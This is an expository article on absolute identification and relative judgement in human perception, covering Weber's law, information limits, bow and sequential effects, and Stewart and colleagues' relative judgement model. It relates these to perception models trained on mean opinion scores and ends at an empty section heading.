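# Relative judgement and absolute identification in human perception, and what they mean for models trained on human ratings

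## Identifying a magnitude, comparing two, and giving a rating

Absolute identification is the task of naming a stimulus, shown alone, by its place in an ordered set that the person already knows. For example, a listener hears one tone and answers "number four of ten". Discrimination is the task of telling two stimuli apart. Both tasks belong to psychophysics, the study of how physical quantities such as frequency, weight or light intensity relate to what people perceive. Gustav Fechner founded the field with a book published in 1860. In a relative judgement, a person assesses one thing against another, such as the stimulus just before it. Some psychologists hold that people rely on relative judgement even when they name a single tone. This claim matters in practice because engineers now train machine-learning models on large numbers of human ratings of speech, sound and images, and a rating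 is also a judgement of one item at a time.

A single set of ten tones can show how the tasks differ. Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, used ten tones, each 12% higher in frequency than the one below. To the nearest hertz, they were 600, 672, 753, 843, 944, 1,057, 1,184, 1,326, 1,486 and 1,664 Hz. Each step is slightly less than a whole tone, the distance from do to re.

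To test discrimination, an experimenter plays two of these tones one after the other and asks which is higher. The question is easy with steps this wide. Around 1,000 Hz, a listener can usually detect a change of roughly 0.6%, a twentieth of the step between neighbouring tones. Naming the direction of a very small change can be harder. Moore (2023), in *Exploiting individual differences to assess the role of place and phase locking*, notes that untrained listeners often struggle to name the direction of a pitch change and may need a lot of practice. Moore therefore asked listeners only to pick the group of tones in which the pitch changed. The tests began with a gap of 80 Hz at 2,000 Hz, or 4%, chosen to be well above what listeners were likely to need. The steps between the ten tones are three times as large.

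In absolute identification, the experimenter plays one tone and the listener answers with a number from 1 to 10. Once a set has more than about five tones, people make frequent mistakes, even when they can easily tell any two neighbouring tones apart. The same happens with loudness, saltiness, line length and many other qualities. People with absolute pitch are a rare exception and can name dozens of notes.

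Psychologists have puzzled over this gap since the 1950s, because a listener who can hear that tone 4 differs from tones 3 and 5, and who has heard all ten many times, seems to have everything needed to recognise tone 4. Stewart and colleagues tested 120 students on sets of six, eight or ten tones. The students gave a higher number to a tone that was lower than the one before it, or the reverse, in only 1.2% of responses. They nearly always knew which way the pitch had moved, but they still often gave the wrong number. The evidence that they knew the direction is indirect, since nobody asked them for a comparison, but it comes from the same people in the same session as the naming errors.

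In a rating task, the experimenter asks, for example, how pleasant a tone is from 1 to 5. As in identification, the listener hears one tone and gives one number, but there is no right answer to check it against.

### Describing a set of stimuli

A stimulus's rank is its position in the set, so the 600 Hz tone has rank 1 and the 1,664 Hz tone has rank 10. In most identification experiments, the rank is also the correct answer. Set size is the number of stimuli, range is the distance from the lowest to the highest, and spacing is the distance between neighbours. Adding tones narrows the spacing if the range is fixed and widens the range if the spacing is fixed, so a drop in accuracy with more tones could have more than one cause.

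Stewart and colleagues dealt with this by building a second set of ten tones with 6% steps, starting at about 769 Hz. It spanned 530 Hz, compared with 1,064 Hz for the wide set, and both sets were centred at about 1,000 Hz. They also made smaller sets from the middle eight and middle six tones of each, so they could vary the spacing and the number of tones independently.

Feedback is the correct label, which the experimenter shows after each response. In the 2005 experiment, a tone played for half a second, the listener pressed a number key, the correct number stayed on the screen for 750 milliseconds, and the next tone followed half a second later. Feedback is meant to help people learn the labels, but it also lets a listener start almost every trial knowing which tone came last.

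### Why the steps are ratios

Stewart and colleagues chose steps of 12%, not steps of so many hertz, because of a regularity that the physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber found in the early nineteenth century. If a person can only just tell 105 grams from 100, that person will need about 210 grams to notice a difference from 200. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2026), in *Psychometric functions for temporal discrimination*, give Weber's law in its usual form:

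ΔS = k × S

S is the physical magnitude, ΔS is the smallest increase a person can detect, and k is the Weber fraction, which is 0.05 for the weights above. Whether a person detects an increase depends on its size as a proportion of S.

Fechner went a step further. He assumed that every just noticeable increase adds the same amount to the sensation, wherever on the scale it occurs. As *A Unified Theory of Psychophysical Laws in Auditory Intensity Perception* (2020) recounts for loudness, he then added up these equal increments by integration and arrived at a logarithm:

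ψ = c × log S

where ψ is the perceived magnitude and c a constant. Take two neighbouring tones, one with frequency S and one with frequency r × S. The perceived distance between them is c × log(rS) − c × log(S), which comes to c × log r. S has dropped out. If the ratio r is the same throughout a set, every step is equally large in perception.

Ten tones spaced equally in hertz from 600 to 1,664 Hz would lie about 118 Hz apart, a rise of 20% at the bottom of the range and less than 8% at the top. If listeners then confused the high tones more often, the experimenter could not tell whether those tones were harder to name or simply sounded closer together.

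Both laws are approximations, and the evidence for them is not equally strong. For pitch, *Effect of diotic versus dichotic presentation on the pitch perception* (2023) supports the use of ratios, reporting that sensitivity to a small change doubles when the percentage difference doubles. For the duration of sounds, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana collected 45 data sets, and curves on a logarithmic scale fit 38 of them better than curves on an ordinary scale. *How animals discriminate between stimulus magnitudes* (2025), which pools many studies across species, reports that discrimination roughly follows Weber's law on average but varies widely from one study to another.

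Fechner's extra assumption is more doubtful. The American psychologist S. S. Stevens replaced the logarithm with a power law, in which perceived magnitude grows as the physical magnitude raised to a fixed power. Other critics objected that how well people discriminate two kinds of sound does not predict how loud each kind seems to them. This dispute matters little for constant-ratio spacing, which needs only Weber's law to make neighbouring stimuli equally easy to tell apart. The spacing in the 2005 experiment was still slightly off, as listeners were about 3% more accurate on the higher half of the tones. The researchers had asked half the participants to number the tones from high to low, and combining the two groups removed the imbalance.

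### Scoring the answers

The obvious score for identification is the share of correct answers, but it is hard to compare across set sizes. Pure guessing gets half the answers right with two tones and a tenth of them right with ten. Psychologists therefore borrowed a measure from the theory of communication. Information transmitted is the amount that the responses reveal about the stimuli, in bits, and one bit is enough to settle a choice between two equally likely possibilities. In symbols it is

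I = Σ p(s, r) × log₂ [ p(s, r) / ( p(s) × p(r) ) ]

where p(s, r) is the share of trials with stimulus s and response r, p(s) and p(r) are the shares of each on their own, and the sum runs over all pairs. If the responses have nothing to do with the stimuli, every logarithm is zero and so is the total.

Perfectly naming two equally likely stimuli transmits 1 bit of information, four transmits 2 bits, and eight transmits 3 bits. Perfectly naming ten tones would transmit 3.3 bits. Two classic studies of pitch found a ceiling of 2.3 bits, which is equivalent to perfectly naming about five tones, since 2 to the power 2.3 is 4.9. A listener who transmits 2.3 bits with ten tones makes errors across the set, mostly by giving a neighbouring number, rather than always naming five tones correctly and missing the rest.

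The measure also doesn't depend on whether the labels are correct. A listener who reverses the scale, always calling tone 1 "ten", tone 2 "nine" and so on, never gives a correct answer but still transmits the full 3.3 bits, because anyone who knew the rule could work out the tone from the response.

A further measure, d′ (pronounced "dee prime"), expresses how well a person tells two neighbouring stimuli apart, regardless of any preference for high or low numbers. For tones 5 and 6, the experimenter finds the share of "6 or higher" answers when tone 6 sounds (hits) and when tone 5 sounds (false alarms), converts both shares into positions on a bell curve, and subtracts the second from the first. A listener with 70% hits and 40% false alarms has a d′ of 0.78. A second listener with 85% hits and 60% false alarms has the same d′, because this listener answers "6 or higher" more readily to both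 tones but is no better at separating them. A d′ of zero means that the person cannot tell the two tones apart.

### Ratings, and models that learn from them

These scoring methods don't carry over neatly to ratings. We can still compute how many bits a rating reveals about which tone the listener heard, but accuracy has no meaning when nobody can say which number was correct. Psychologists also haven't agreed on how the numbers people give relate to the differences they can detect. Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2024), in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli*, call the relationship "controversial and unresolved". The Simons Foundation's *Two Neuroscience Laws Governing How We Sense the World Finally United* (2024), a plain-language account of their work, describes a split between Weber's law for comparisons and Stevens's power law for judgements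 on a scale, such as 1 to 10.

Zhou and colleagues propose that people use the same internal representation of a stimulus to rate it and to detect changes in it. A rating reflects the average value of that representation, while the ability to detect a change also depends on how much the representation fluctuates. On this view, a rating is an imprecise measurement of a value that belongs to the stimulus. Stewart and colleagues question whether people have such a value to consult. They argue that a listener identifies a tone by taking its difference from the previous tone and adding that to the previous label. They also cite evidence that when people assign numbers to magnitudes, the numbers vary roughly a hundred times as much as expected from how well people discriminate the same stimuli.

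People who collect ratings usually deal with such variation by averaging. The mean opinion score (MOS) is the average rating an item receives from several people. If four listeners give a recording 3, 4, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale, its MOS is 4.0. Averaging reduces errors that differ at random from person to person, so with sixteen raters the typical error is a quarter of what it is with one. It doesn't remove an influence that all the raters share. If all sixteen heard the recording right after a very poor one, and this raised each rating by half a point, the MOS would be half a point too high, and adding raters who heard the recordings in the same order would not correct it.

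A perception model is a machine-learning model trained to predict human perceptual judgements, such as how natural synthetic speech sounds or how good a compressed photograph looks. In the simplest case, engineers start with a collection of recordings, each with its MOS. The model produces a number for each recording, and a training program slightly adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce the squared difference between that number and the MOS. The program repeats this over the whole collection many times. The model can then score recordings that nobody has rated, which is much cheaper than hiring listeners.

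The training data in this arrangement contain recordings and scores but not what each listener heard beforehand, so the model has to treat every score as a fact about the recording alone. That would be harmless if raters judged each recording on a fixed inner scale, but listeners who had just seen the correct label for the last tone, and who almost always knew whether the pitch had gone up or down, still could not reliably name the next one. Raters of speech or images have no correct labels to guide them. If people judge single things partly by what came before, a rating may partly reflect the earlier items as well as the one being rated.

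## What people do when they identify magnitudes

*Relativity in Human Judgment* (Laming, 2025) describes an early absolute identification experiment that Irwin Pollack ran in 1952. Six listeners heard a pure tone for two and a half seconds and identified it by number, with 1 for the lowest frequency. Pollack then told them the correct number and played another tone about 25 seconds later. The set contained from 2 to 14 tones, all between 100 and 8,000 Hz.

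With two, three or four tones, the listeners made almost no errors. Errors appeared at five tones, and beyond that they increased so quickly that adding tones hardly increased the information transmitted. It levelled off at 2.3 bits, equivalent to identifying about five tones without error. Laming compares this with the roughly 2,000 just noticeable differences in pitch that a listener can hear over the same range.

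### The limit for different qualities

Wendell Garner found a similar ceiling for loudness in 1953, at 2.2 bits. In 1956 George Miller compared the results then available for several senses and noticed how little they varied. They averaged 2.6 bits, or between six and seven categories. Miller concluded that a limit of about this size is built into people, either by learning or by the design of the nervous system.

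Stewart and colleagues later compiled a longer list, and Laming converted the bits into the number of stimuli a person could name without error. The table gives the lowest and highest limits for some of these qualities.

| Quality | Limit (bits) | Equivalent number of stimuli |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of an odour | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Saltiness, sweetness | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Electric current on the skin | 1.7 | 3.2 |
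| Loudness | 1.9–2.2 | 3.7–4.6 |
| Pitch | 1.6–2.3 | 3.0–4.9 |
| Brightness | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Area of a square | 2.0–2.8 | 4.0–7.0 |
| Line length | 2.4–3.0 | 5.3–8.0 |
| Hue | 3.1–3.5 | 8.6–11.3 |
| Position between two marks | 3.2–3.9 | 9.2–14.9 |
| Angle of a line | 2.8–4.5 | 7.0–22.6 |

Laming puts the general limit at five stimuli and attributes the higher figures to reference points. The pointer experiments gave people two scale marks to judge from. People can compare a sloping line with the vertical and the horizontal, and Laming thinks yellow may serve as a reference point among hues. The highest figure for angle comes from a study in a darkened cinema, where the vertical and horizontal arguably still divided the range of slopes into four. This account is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the figures for line length and area are also above five, since Laming names no reference point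 for either.

The limits on identification also vary much less than people's ability to discriminate. A person needs a change of about 17% to notice a difference in the strength of an odour, but only 0.8% to notice a difference in the gap between hanging threads, a roughly twentyfold difference. Yet people can identify only about three times as many positions between two marks as strengths of odour, even with the marks to help them.

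The limit applies to stimuli that differ in a single quality. When Pollack varied both the loudness and the frequency of tones, listeners could identify more than five, but far fewer than the 25 possible combinations of five loudnesses and five frequencies.

### Why wider spacing soon stops helping

In 1972, Louis Braida and Nathaniel Durlach tested whether people stop confusing neighbouring tones when the tones are further apart in loudness. They used ten loudness levels of a 1,000 Hz tone. In different blocks of trials, neighbouring levels were between 0.25 and 6 decibels apart, and each of three listeners gave about 1,875 answers at each spacing. Information transmitted rose over the three closest spacings, up to 1 decibel, and then levelled off, even as the full range from softest to loudest grew from 9 to 54 decibels.

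Results for pitch are much the same. Pollack compared a set of tones between 100 and 500 Hz with one between 100 and 8,000 Hz, which covers almost three times as many octaves. The number of tones that listeners could in effect name without error rose only from 3.5 to 4. In a 2002 experiment that Stewart and colleagues describe, Brown, Neath and Chater spaced tones 3.7%, 5.0% or 7.6% apart and found nearly the same pattern of wrong answers each time.

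Very close spacing limits performance because people have trouble hearing the differences. But once the stimuli are easy to tell apart, the remaining errors must have another cause.

Widening the range of a set can even make some of its members harder to identify. Lockhead and Hinson (1986) asked people to identify three tones at 58, 60 and 62 decibels. When the experimenters lowered the softest tone to 54 decibels, listeners confused the other two more often, although those two had not changed. Raising the loudest tone to 66 decibels likewise made listeners confuse the two softer ones more often. How well a person can identify a tone therefore depends partly on which other tones are in the set.

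### Whether practice lifts the limit

For decades, psychologists believed that practice did little to improve identification. Pollack's listeners stayed at 2.3 bits after several days of practice. In 1977 Weber, Green and Luce paid people for good performance over 12,000 trials with only six loudness levels, and accuracy improved by 8.5% between the first 2,000 trials and the last 2,000. Robert Nosofsky, who studies identification, spent days practising with tones in a soundproof booth and hardly improved.

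Rouder, Morey and colleagues (2004), in *Learning in a unidimensional absolute identification task*, challenged this belief with lines of different lengths. Two of the researchers took part with sets of 13, 20 and 30 lines, and a third person with no stake in the research joined them for the set of 30. One participant was nearly perfect within five sessions on the 13 lines and within four on the 20. On the 30 lines, the average share of correct answers rose from 42% to 70% over six sessions.

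Rouder and colleagues tested three people, two of them authors, which is a weak basis for a general claim. *Revising the limits of learning in Absolute Identification* (Dodds, Donkin and colleagues, 2009) therefore repeated the 30-line experiment with twelve new participants over ten sessions. Rouder and colleagues had allowed two attempts at each line, so half of the new participants got two attempts and the other half got the usual one. Information transmitted rose by 0.84 bits with two attempts and 0.76 bits with one. A gain of 0.84 bits multiplies the equivalent number of stimuli by about 1.8.

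Participants could have judged each line against the edge of the screen. In a second experiment, Dodds and colleagues replaced the lines with pairs of dots, darkened the room, covered the edges of the monitor and hid the answer buttons until the dots had gone. All six participants improved, by 0.55 bits on average, and were still improving at the end. The gain was smaller than in the first experiment, so the edges may have helped there, but they can't account for all of the learning.

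A larger series of experiments from the same laboratory, published in 2011, tested 58 people on various kinds of stimuli. After about ten hours of practice, 22 of them could in effect name more than nine stimuli without error, and the best reached 17.5 out of 36.

Dodds and colleagues suggest that people improve when they start at a fairly high level and practise on a large set, which would explain why earlier researchers saw so little learning. Across their 18 participants, those who started better also gained more (a correlation of 0.57), although they had less room to improve. The suggestion would also explain the failures with loudness, since nobody can make 30 clearly different loudness levels without some being painful and others inaudible. The evidence on set size is weaker because it rests on a comparison with a separate experiment, in which people who practised on 16 lines or 16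 tones improved for a while and then levelled off. Motivation also varied a great deal between participants. The safest reading is that practice can raise the limit for visual lengths and distances, sometimes by a lot, but has raised the limit for loudness very little.

### Better performance at the ends

People identify the smallest and largest stimuli in a set most accurately and those in the middle least accurately, so a graph of accuracy against rank is U-shaped. Psychologists call this the bow effect. Neither practice nor wider spacing between the stimuli removes it.

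The bow in accuracy deepens as the set grows. Lacouture and Marley (1995) tested five set sizes, keeping the distance between neighbouring stimuli constant. People could tell stimuli 5 and 6 apart almost perfectly when those two made up the whole set, but accuracy on them dropped considerably when they were in the middle of a larger set.

The bow arises partly because there is less room for error at the ends of the range. Suppose a listener's impression of each of ten tones is right half the time, one place too low a quarter of the time and one place too high a quarter of the time. The listener names tone 5 correctly on 50% of trials. For tone 1, an impression that is too low still leads to the answer "one", because there is no lower answer to choose, so accuracy rises to 75%. When Weber, Green and Luce corrected their data for this advantage, the bow shrank a great deal.

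The same reasoning would also predict the wrong shape, however. In the example, tones 2 to 9 all come out at 50%, so the curve is flat, with a raised point at each end. The curves from real experiments fall gradually from both ends towards the middle. Stewart and colleagues point out that most errors are only one or two places wide, so the lack of room beyond the last tone can't help tones well inside the set.

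The measure d′ is also higher for pairs of neighbouring stimuli near the ends than for pairs in the middle, which means that people separate the end stimuli better. The lack of a number below 1 to answer with can't explain this, because d′ for tones 1 and 2 depends only on how often the answer crosses the boundary between them.

The data also don't support explaining the bow by a preference for the lowest and highest numbers, although such a preference could produce a similar pattern in raw accuracy. William Siegel found the bow in 1972 in data where people used the end answers no more often than the middle ones. In the 2005 experiment, the students showed the bow even though they avoided the end numbers.

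Testing the same person on sets of several sizes can blur the effect, because some stimuli come up more often than others and the extra practice improves performance on them. Dodds, Donkin and colleagues found in *Stimulus-specific learning* that this can disrupt the bow. Stewart and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each person a single set.

### The influence of earlier stimuli

The limit and the bow are both averages over many trials, but the answers also depend on the order of the stimuli. Holland and Lockhead (1968) asked three people to identify ten loudness levels of a 1,200 Hz tone, spanning 25 decibels and played in random order, and told them the correct answer after each trial. They calculated the error on each trial as the response minus the correct number. They then averaged the errors according to which tone had come one trial earlier, two trials earlier and so on, with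 1,200 to 1,600 answers in each average.

People's answers were biased towards the previous tone, an effect called assimilation. After a loud tone, they tended to give a number that was too high, and after a soft tone one that was too low. Tones from two or more trials back had the opposite effect, called contrast. For example, if the tone three trials earlier was loud, people tended to give a number that was slightly too low. Contrast was weaker than assimilation and faded out after about five trials.

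Ward and Lockhead (1970) found the same pattern with loudness. The further apart the current and previous tones were, the larger the error towards the previous tone. A habit of repeating the last answer would not produce this result by itself, because people would repeat it most often when the two tones were similar.

It is harder to say what pulls the answer, because the previous stimulus, response and feedback nearly always agree in a normal experiment. Ward and Lockhead separated some of them in 1971. They made a line-length task harder by showing the lines dimly and briefly, so people often answered wrongly. Assimilation grew, and it followed the line shown on the previous trial rather than the answer people had given. In a second task, people saw no lines and guessed a number before seeing the "correct" one. Their guesses leaned towards the previous trial's "correct" number, so the feedback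 must have had an influence of its own. Neither result separates the effect of the previous stimulus from that of its label when both are present, as they are in ordinary identification.

Laming doubts that people respond to older stimuli at all. If the tone two trials back changes the previous answer, and the previous answer changes the current one, a simple average will show an effect of the older tone even if it had no direct influence. In 1977 Jesteadt, Luce and Green asked people to estimate loudness freely and controlled for the responses in between. The previous trial affected the estimates, and earlier trials added almost nothing. Their task had no right answers or feedback, so the result does not settle what happens in identification, but it is a reason for caution about how far back a listener's memory reaches.

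### Repeats and small steps

When the same stimulus comes twice in a row, people almost always identify it correctly the second time. Siegel found this with tones, and also found that a single different tone in between caused a large drop in accuracy, while further tones caused only a small additional drop. Pollack played a reference tone and announced its number. If the next tone was the same, listeners identified it as accurately as if they could name 10.6 tones without error. The benefit did not extend to neighbouring tones.

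Luce, Nosofsky, Green and Smith (1982) asked whether small changes help more generally. They used loudness levels and arranged the order of the tones in four ways:

- each tone was the same as the last one, or one step softer or louder;
- each tone lay within two steps of the last one;
- the order was random;
- each tone was at least four steps away from the last one.

All levels came up equally often in each condition, so only the order differed. Measured by d′, people separated neighbouring levels best in the first condition and progressively worse in each later one. All four conditions showed a bow.

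The researchers needed d′ because the share of correct answers is misleading when the order of the tones restricts what can come next. With large steps, a listener who has just heard a middle tone has only a few possible answers left, and so is more likely to guess correctly. People gave a larger share of correct answers with large steps than with a random order, but their d′ was lower.

Studies disagree about how much it helps when, in a random order, a tone happens to be close to the previous one. Three groups working with loudness, including Luce and colleagues, found only a slight gain in d′ when the tone was within one step of the last. Stewart and colleagues made the same comparison in their own pitch data and found a large gain. They attribute the difference to using pitch instead of loudness, or to some other detail of procedure. Their result is also evidence against the idea that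 people get repeats right only because they prefer to repeat their last response, since d′ corrects for that preference. But the small steps include exact repeats, so the gain doesn't show how much it helps when a tone is close to the last one but not identical.

For loudness, small steps seem to help mainly when several come in a row. Nosofsky found in 1983 that accuracy after a small step was higher if the step before it had also been small.

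### The whole pattern in one experiment

These findings came from different laboratories, which had used different people, stimuli and procedures, and nobody had raw data that showed all of them together. The average curves might have combined listeners who showed only a bow with listeners who showed only sequence effects, or the sizes of the effects might have been inconsistent with one another. Stewart and colleagues designed their first experiment to find out.

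They assigned the 120 students at random to six groups of 20, one for each combination of set size and step. A session lasted 45 minutes and contained seven blocks of 120 tones, or 840 answers per person. The order was random, except that every tone came up equally often in each block. The researchers left out the first ten trials of every block so that each answer they analysed had at least ten trials before it. They also excluded one student whose accuracy was far below the rest of the group's, which left 119. For most of the analysis they used the last five blocks, when performance had roughly settled.

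| Step between tones | 6 tones | 8 tones | 10 tones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.26 bits | 1.26 bits | 1.26 bits |
| 12% | 1.52 bits | 1.39 bits | 1.41 bits |

Perfect answers would have transmitted 2.6 bits with six tones and 3.3 bits with ten. The students transmitted the same amount regardless of set size. Doubling the step between tones added 0.13 to 0.26 bits, a small but statistically reliable gain. In separate analyses of accuracy for each set size, the wider steps made a reliable difference only with six tones.

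These figures correspond to naming only two or three tones without error. They are close to the 1.6 bits that Siegel found but well below Pollack's 2.3 bits. Differences in procedure may explain part of the gap with Pollack's result, as Pollack left about 25 seconds between tones and filled the pause with noise, whereas the students had only a short, silent pause. The number of bits a person can transmit therefore varies, even for one quality such as pitch, but across experiments it stops rising once the set grows past a handful of stimuli.

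All six groups showed the bow, which was deeper for larger sets, and assimilation to the previous tone. In Holland and Lockhead's earlier experiment, the tone two trials back had the strongest contrast effect. For the students, that tone had little effect, and the strongest contrast came from tones three or four trials back. Stewart and colleagues suspect, based on unpublished data, that the time between trials contributes to this difference.

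To check individuals, they first compared each person's accuracy on the end tones with accuracy on the tones in between. They then fitted a simple equation to each person's answers:

Rₙ = a₀Sₙ + a₁Sₙ₋₁ + a₂Sₙ₋₂ + …

Rₙ is the response on the current trial, Sₙ is the rank of the current tone, Sₙ₋₁ is the rank of the tone before it, and so on. a₀, a₁ and a₂ are fitted weights. A positive a₁ means assimilation to the previous tone, and negative weights on earlier tones mean contrast. If a₁ were 0.1, a person's response would average 0.9 higher after tone 10 than after tone 1.

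Of the 119 students, 100 showed a bow, assimilation and contrast together, so the averages describe most individual listeners fairly well. The equation includes earlier tones but not earlier responses, so it cannot resolve Laming's question of whether contrast is direct or passes from one response to the next. It does show that the same people who transmit little more than one bit of information also make errors that depend systematically on the tones they have just heard. Stewart and colleagues used this data set to test whether their model could reproduce all these effects with a single set of parameter values.

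## How the relative judgement model works

*Absolute Identification Is Relative* (Stewart, 2007) uses a simple case to illustrate what Stewart and colleagues call the relative judgement model. A listener has just learned that the last tone was number 4. The next tone sounds three steps higher, so the listener answers "seven". The listener needs to judge the distance between the two tones and remember the last label, but doesn't need to remember what tone 7 sounds like.

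Most other theories assume that listeners have a long-term magnitude memory, a lasting memory of how large, loud or high particular stimuli are. The 2005 paper gives reasons to doubt that people's memory is good enough for the task. In experiments on memory for pitch, a listener hears a tone, waits, and then decides whether a second tone is the same. Listeners do worse the longer they wait, and worse still if they hear a similar tone in between. In an identification experiment with ten tones, a listener hears about nine other tones, on average, before the same tone is repeated.

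Some evidence suggests that people do keep long-term memories of magnitude. Listeners forget little when the experimenter uses the same first tone on every trial. Ward and Lockhead also changed the loudness of a whole set of tones from one day to the next and found that people's answers leaned towards the previous day's labels, so some memory of loudness must have lasted a day. Stewart and colleagues therefore claim only that people's long-term memories of magnitude are too vague for identification or that people don't use them. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* (Guest, Adelman and Kent, 2016), however, reports evidence against a role for relative judgement in the task.

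### Two earlier proposals

The main idea is older than the 2005 paper. Holland and Lockhead, in *Sequential effects in absolute judgments of loudness*, suggested that a listener uses the last tone and its correct number as a standard, judges how many steps separate the new tone from the last one, and adds those steps to the number. Their main evidence was that their three listeners answered most consistently when the new tone was close to the last one and less consistently as the distance grew, as we would expect if they were judging distances.

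They also tested simpler explanations for assimilation. One was that listeners overcorrect after a mistake, but the next answer averaged almost the same after an answer two steps too high (5.49) as after one two steps too low (5.46). Another was that unsure listeners repeat their last answer. Listeners did so on 13.8% of trials, compared with 10% expected by chance, but repetition can't explain why the answers shifted all along the scale.

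Holland and Lockhead explained assimilation and contrast by assuming that a listener's memory of the last tone drifts towards the average of the tones before it, with recent tones counting most. In their illustration, tone 2 follows tone 3, and higher tones earlier on have pulled the memory of tone 3 up to 4. Tone 2 now seems two steps below the last tone, so the listener subtracts two from the label 3 and answers "one". The tones before a low tone have usually been higher, so the memory of the low tone drifts up and the next answer tends to be too low. After a high tone, the memory drifts down and the next answer tends to be too high. This bias towards the last tone is assimilation. Contrast is a bias away from the earlier tones, and it arises because the higher those tones were, the further up the memory drifts and the lower the next answer is.

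Stewart and colleagues kept the idea of adding a distance to the last label but rejected this explanation of the errors. People's answers usually lean towards the last tone, whichever pair of tones they hear, but in the illustration the answer "one" is further from the last tone's label, 3, than the correct answer is.

In 1984 Donald Laming made the more general claim that nearly all judgements of continuous sensory qualities are "relative to the immediate context in which they are made" (quoted in his 2025 book). He also proposed that the comparison is crude, and that a listener can only judge a tone to be much less than the last one, less, equal, more or much more. Five outcomes can carry at most 2.3 bits, which matches the ceiling Pollack found for pitch. In the 1984 model, the spread of answers depends mainly on the average squared jump from tone to tone, so it also explained why people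 do better when successive tones are close together. The model did not explain the bow, and Laming thought assimilation and contrast would need a further principle.

The 2005 model combines the two proposals, but its listener judges the size of a difference on a continuous scale instead of using Laming's five categories. Errors come from other parts of the model.

### From a difference to an answer

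The calculation starts with the difference between two tones. If Xₙ is the frequency of the tone on trial n and Xₙ₋₁ is the frequency of the tone before it, the listener registers

Dₙ = A × ln(Xₙ / Xₙ₋₁)

where ln is the natural logarithm and A is a constant for the quality in question, such as pitch. The ratio comes from Weber's law. If each tone in the set is r times as high in frequency as the one below, this becomes

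Dₙ = A × ln(r) × (Sₙ − Sₙ₋₁)

where Sₙ is the rank of the current tone. The difference is then the number of steps between the tones multiplied by a constant. Stewart and colleagues absorb that constant into a later part of the model, so D is simply a number of steps. Going from tone 3 to tone 5, D is 2.

The listener does not perceive this difference cleanly, because traces of earlier differences mix with it. The contaminated difference is

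Cₙ = Dₙ + α₁Dₙ₋₁ + α₂Dₙ₋₂ + α₃Dₙ₋₃ + …

Each α is a weight between 0 and 1. Earlier differences get smaller weights because they are harder to confuse with the current one. Psychologists often assume that memories get mixed up, but this model makes the unusual assumption that the listener mixes up differences between tones and has no lasting record of the tones themselves.

Next, the listener converts the difference into steps on the response scale by dividing it by λ, the listener's estimate of the size of one step. If λ is 1, the estimate is exact. If λ is below 1, the listener underestimates the step size and counts too many steps. The listener then adds the result to the previous feedback, Fₙ₋₁.

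Most of the error enters at this point, as mapping noise, which is random error in turning a perceived difference into a response. The listener has a fixed capacity for placing a tone among the possible answers. But the direction of the change already rules some answers out. If the last tone was number 4 and the new one is higher, the listener has six answers left, from 5 to 10. If the last tone was number 6, only four are left. The same capacity then has fewer answers to cover, and the listener confuses them less. Stewart and colleagues justify this assumption by their finding that listeners almost never get the direction wrong. The full equation is

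Rₙ = Fₙ₋₁ + Cₙ/λ + ρσZ

Z is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, σ is the mapping noise, and ρ is the number of answers still possible. In a set of N tones, ρ is N − Fₙ₋₁ when the new tone seems higher and Fₙ₋₁ − 1 when it seems lower. If Cₙ is within half a step of zero, the listener treats the tone as a repeat, and ρ is 1.

The researchers don't explain how a fixed capacity produces noise in proportion to the number of answers. They point out that several rival models, which do specify a mechanism, also predict more confusion when there are more answers to choose from.

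Rₙ is a point on a continuous scale, such as 4.38, so the listener still has to choose a whole number. The obvious rule would be to round, with boundaries at 1.5, 2.5 and so on. But rounding isn't the best policy when the impressions are noisy. W. James and Charles Stein proved in 1961 that someone estimating three or more averages from one noisy observation each does better overall by moving every estimate towards the average of them all. For example, a baseball player's batting average next season will probably be closer to the league average than this season's figure. In the same way, an extreme value of Rₙ probably overstates how extreme the tone was. A listener who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore answer "one" or "ten" only when the impression is very extreme. The boundary between answers r and r + 1 lies at

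xᵣ = m + (r + ½ − m) / (1 − c)

where m is the middle of the scale, 5.5 for ten tones, and c sets how far the boundaries spread outwards. When c is 0.111, the boundary between "one" and "two" moves from 1.5 to 1.0, and the boundary between "nine" and "ten" moves from 9.5 to 10.0. This formula matches the best possible boundaries almost perfectly, and when Stewart later let each boundary vary freely to fit people's answers, the boundaries settled in almost the same places.

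The spread boundaries also explain why the students in the 2005 experiment avoided the end numbers and gave answers that were too high for low tones and too low for high ones.

The table gives the values that best fit the average data from that experiment.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| α₁ to α₅ | How much each of the five preceding differences mixes with the current one | 0.112, 0.101, 0.076, 0.054, 0.035 |
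| λ | The difference that counts as one number | 0.961 |
| σ | Mapping noise for each answer still possible | 0.216 |
| c | How far the boundaries spread from the middle | 0.111 |

### A worked trial

Suppose a listener with these values hears tones 9, 3 and 5 from a set of ten, and has just learned that the second tone was number 3. For simplicity, this example ignores everything before the 9.

1. The new tone is two steps above the last one, so Dₙ is 2.
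2. The difference before that was a fall of six steps, from 9 to 3. Its trace is 0.112 × (−6), or −0.67, so the contaminated difference is 1.33.
3. Dividing 1.33 by 0.961 gives 1.38, and adding the feedback gives an average response of 4.38.
4. The tone sounds higher than tone 3, so seven answers remain. The standard deviation of the noise is 7 × 0.216, or 1.51.
5. The boundaries around "four" are at 3.25 and 4.38, and those around "five" are at 4.38 and 5.50. The listener gives the number of whichever band Rₙ falls in.

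| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trials | 1% | 6% | 16% | 27% | 27% | 16% | 6% | 1% | under 1% |

The listener is right only about a quarter of the time, and "four" is as likely as "five". The fall from 9 to 3 makes the rise to 5 seem smaller than it was. Without this contamination, the average response would be 5.08, and the listener would say "five" 29% of the time and "four" 21%.

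If the listener had heard tone 5 before tone 9, the rise of four steps would leave a trace of 0.101 × 4, or 0.40, in the opposite direction. The average response would then be 4.80.

In the table, the answers 1, 2 and 3 make up 23% of the total, although the listener should have ruled them out on hearing that the new tone was higher. This happens because the bell curve has no cut-off there. In the model, the listener would go the wrong way and answer "one" or "two" on 7% of trials, but the students made such errors in only 1.2% of their responses. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that their equations for the noise are not a detailed account of how people combine the difference with the feedback.

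### Why answers lean towards the last tone and away from earlier ones

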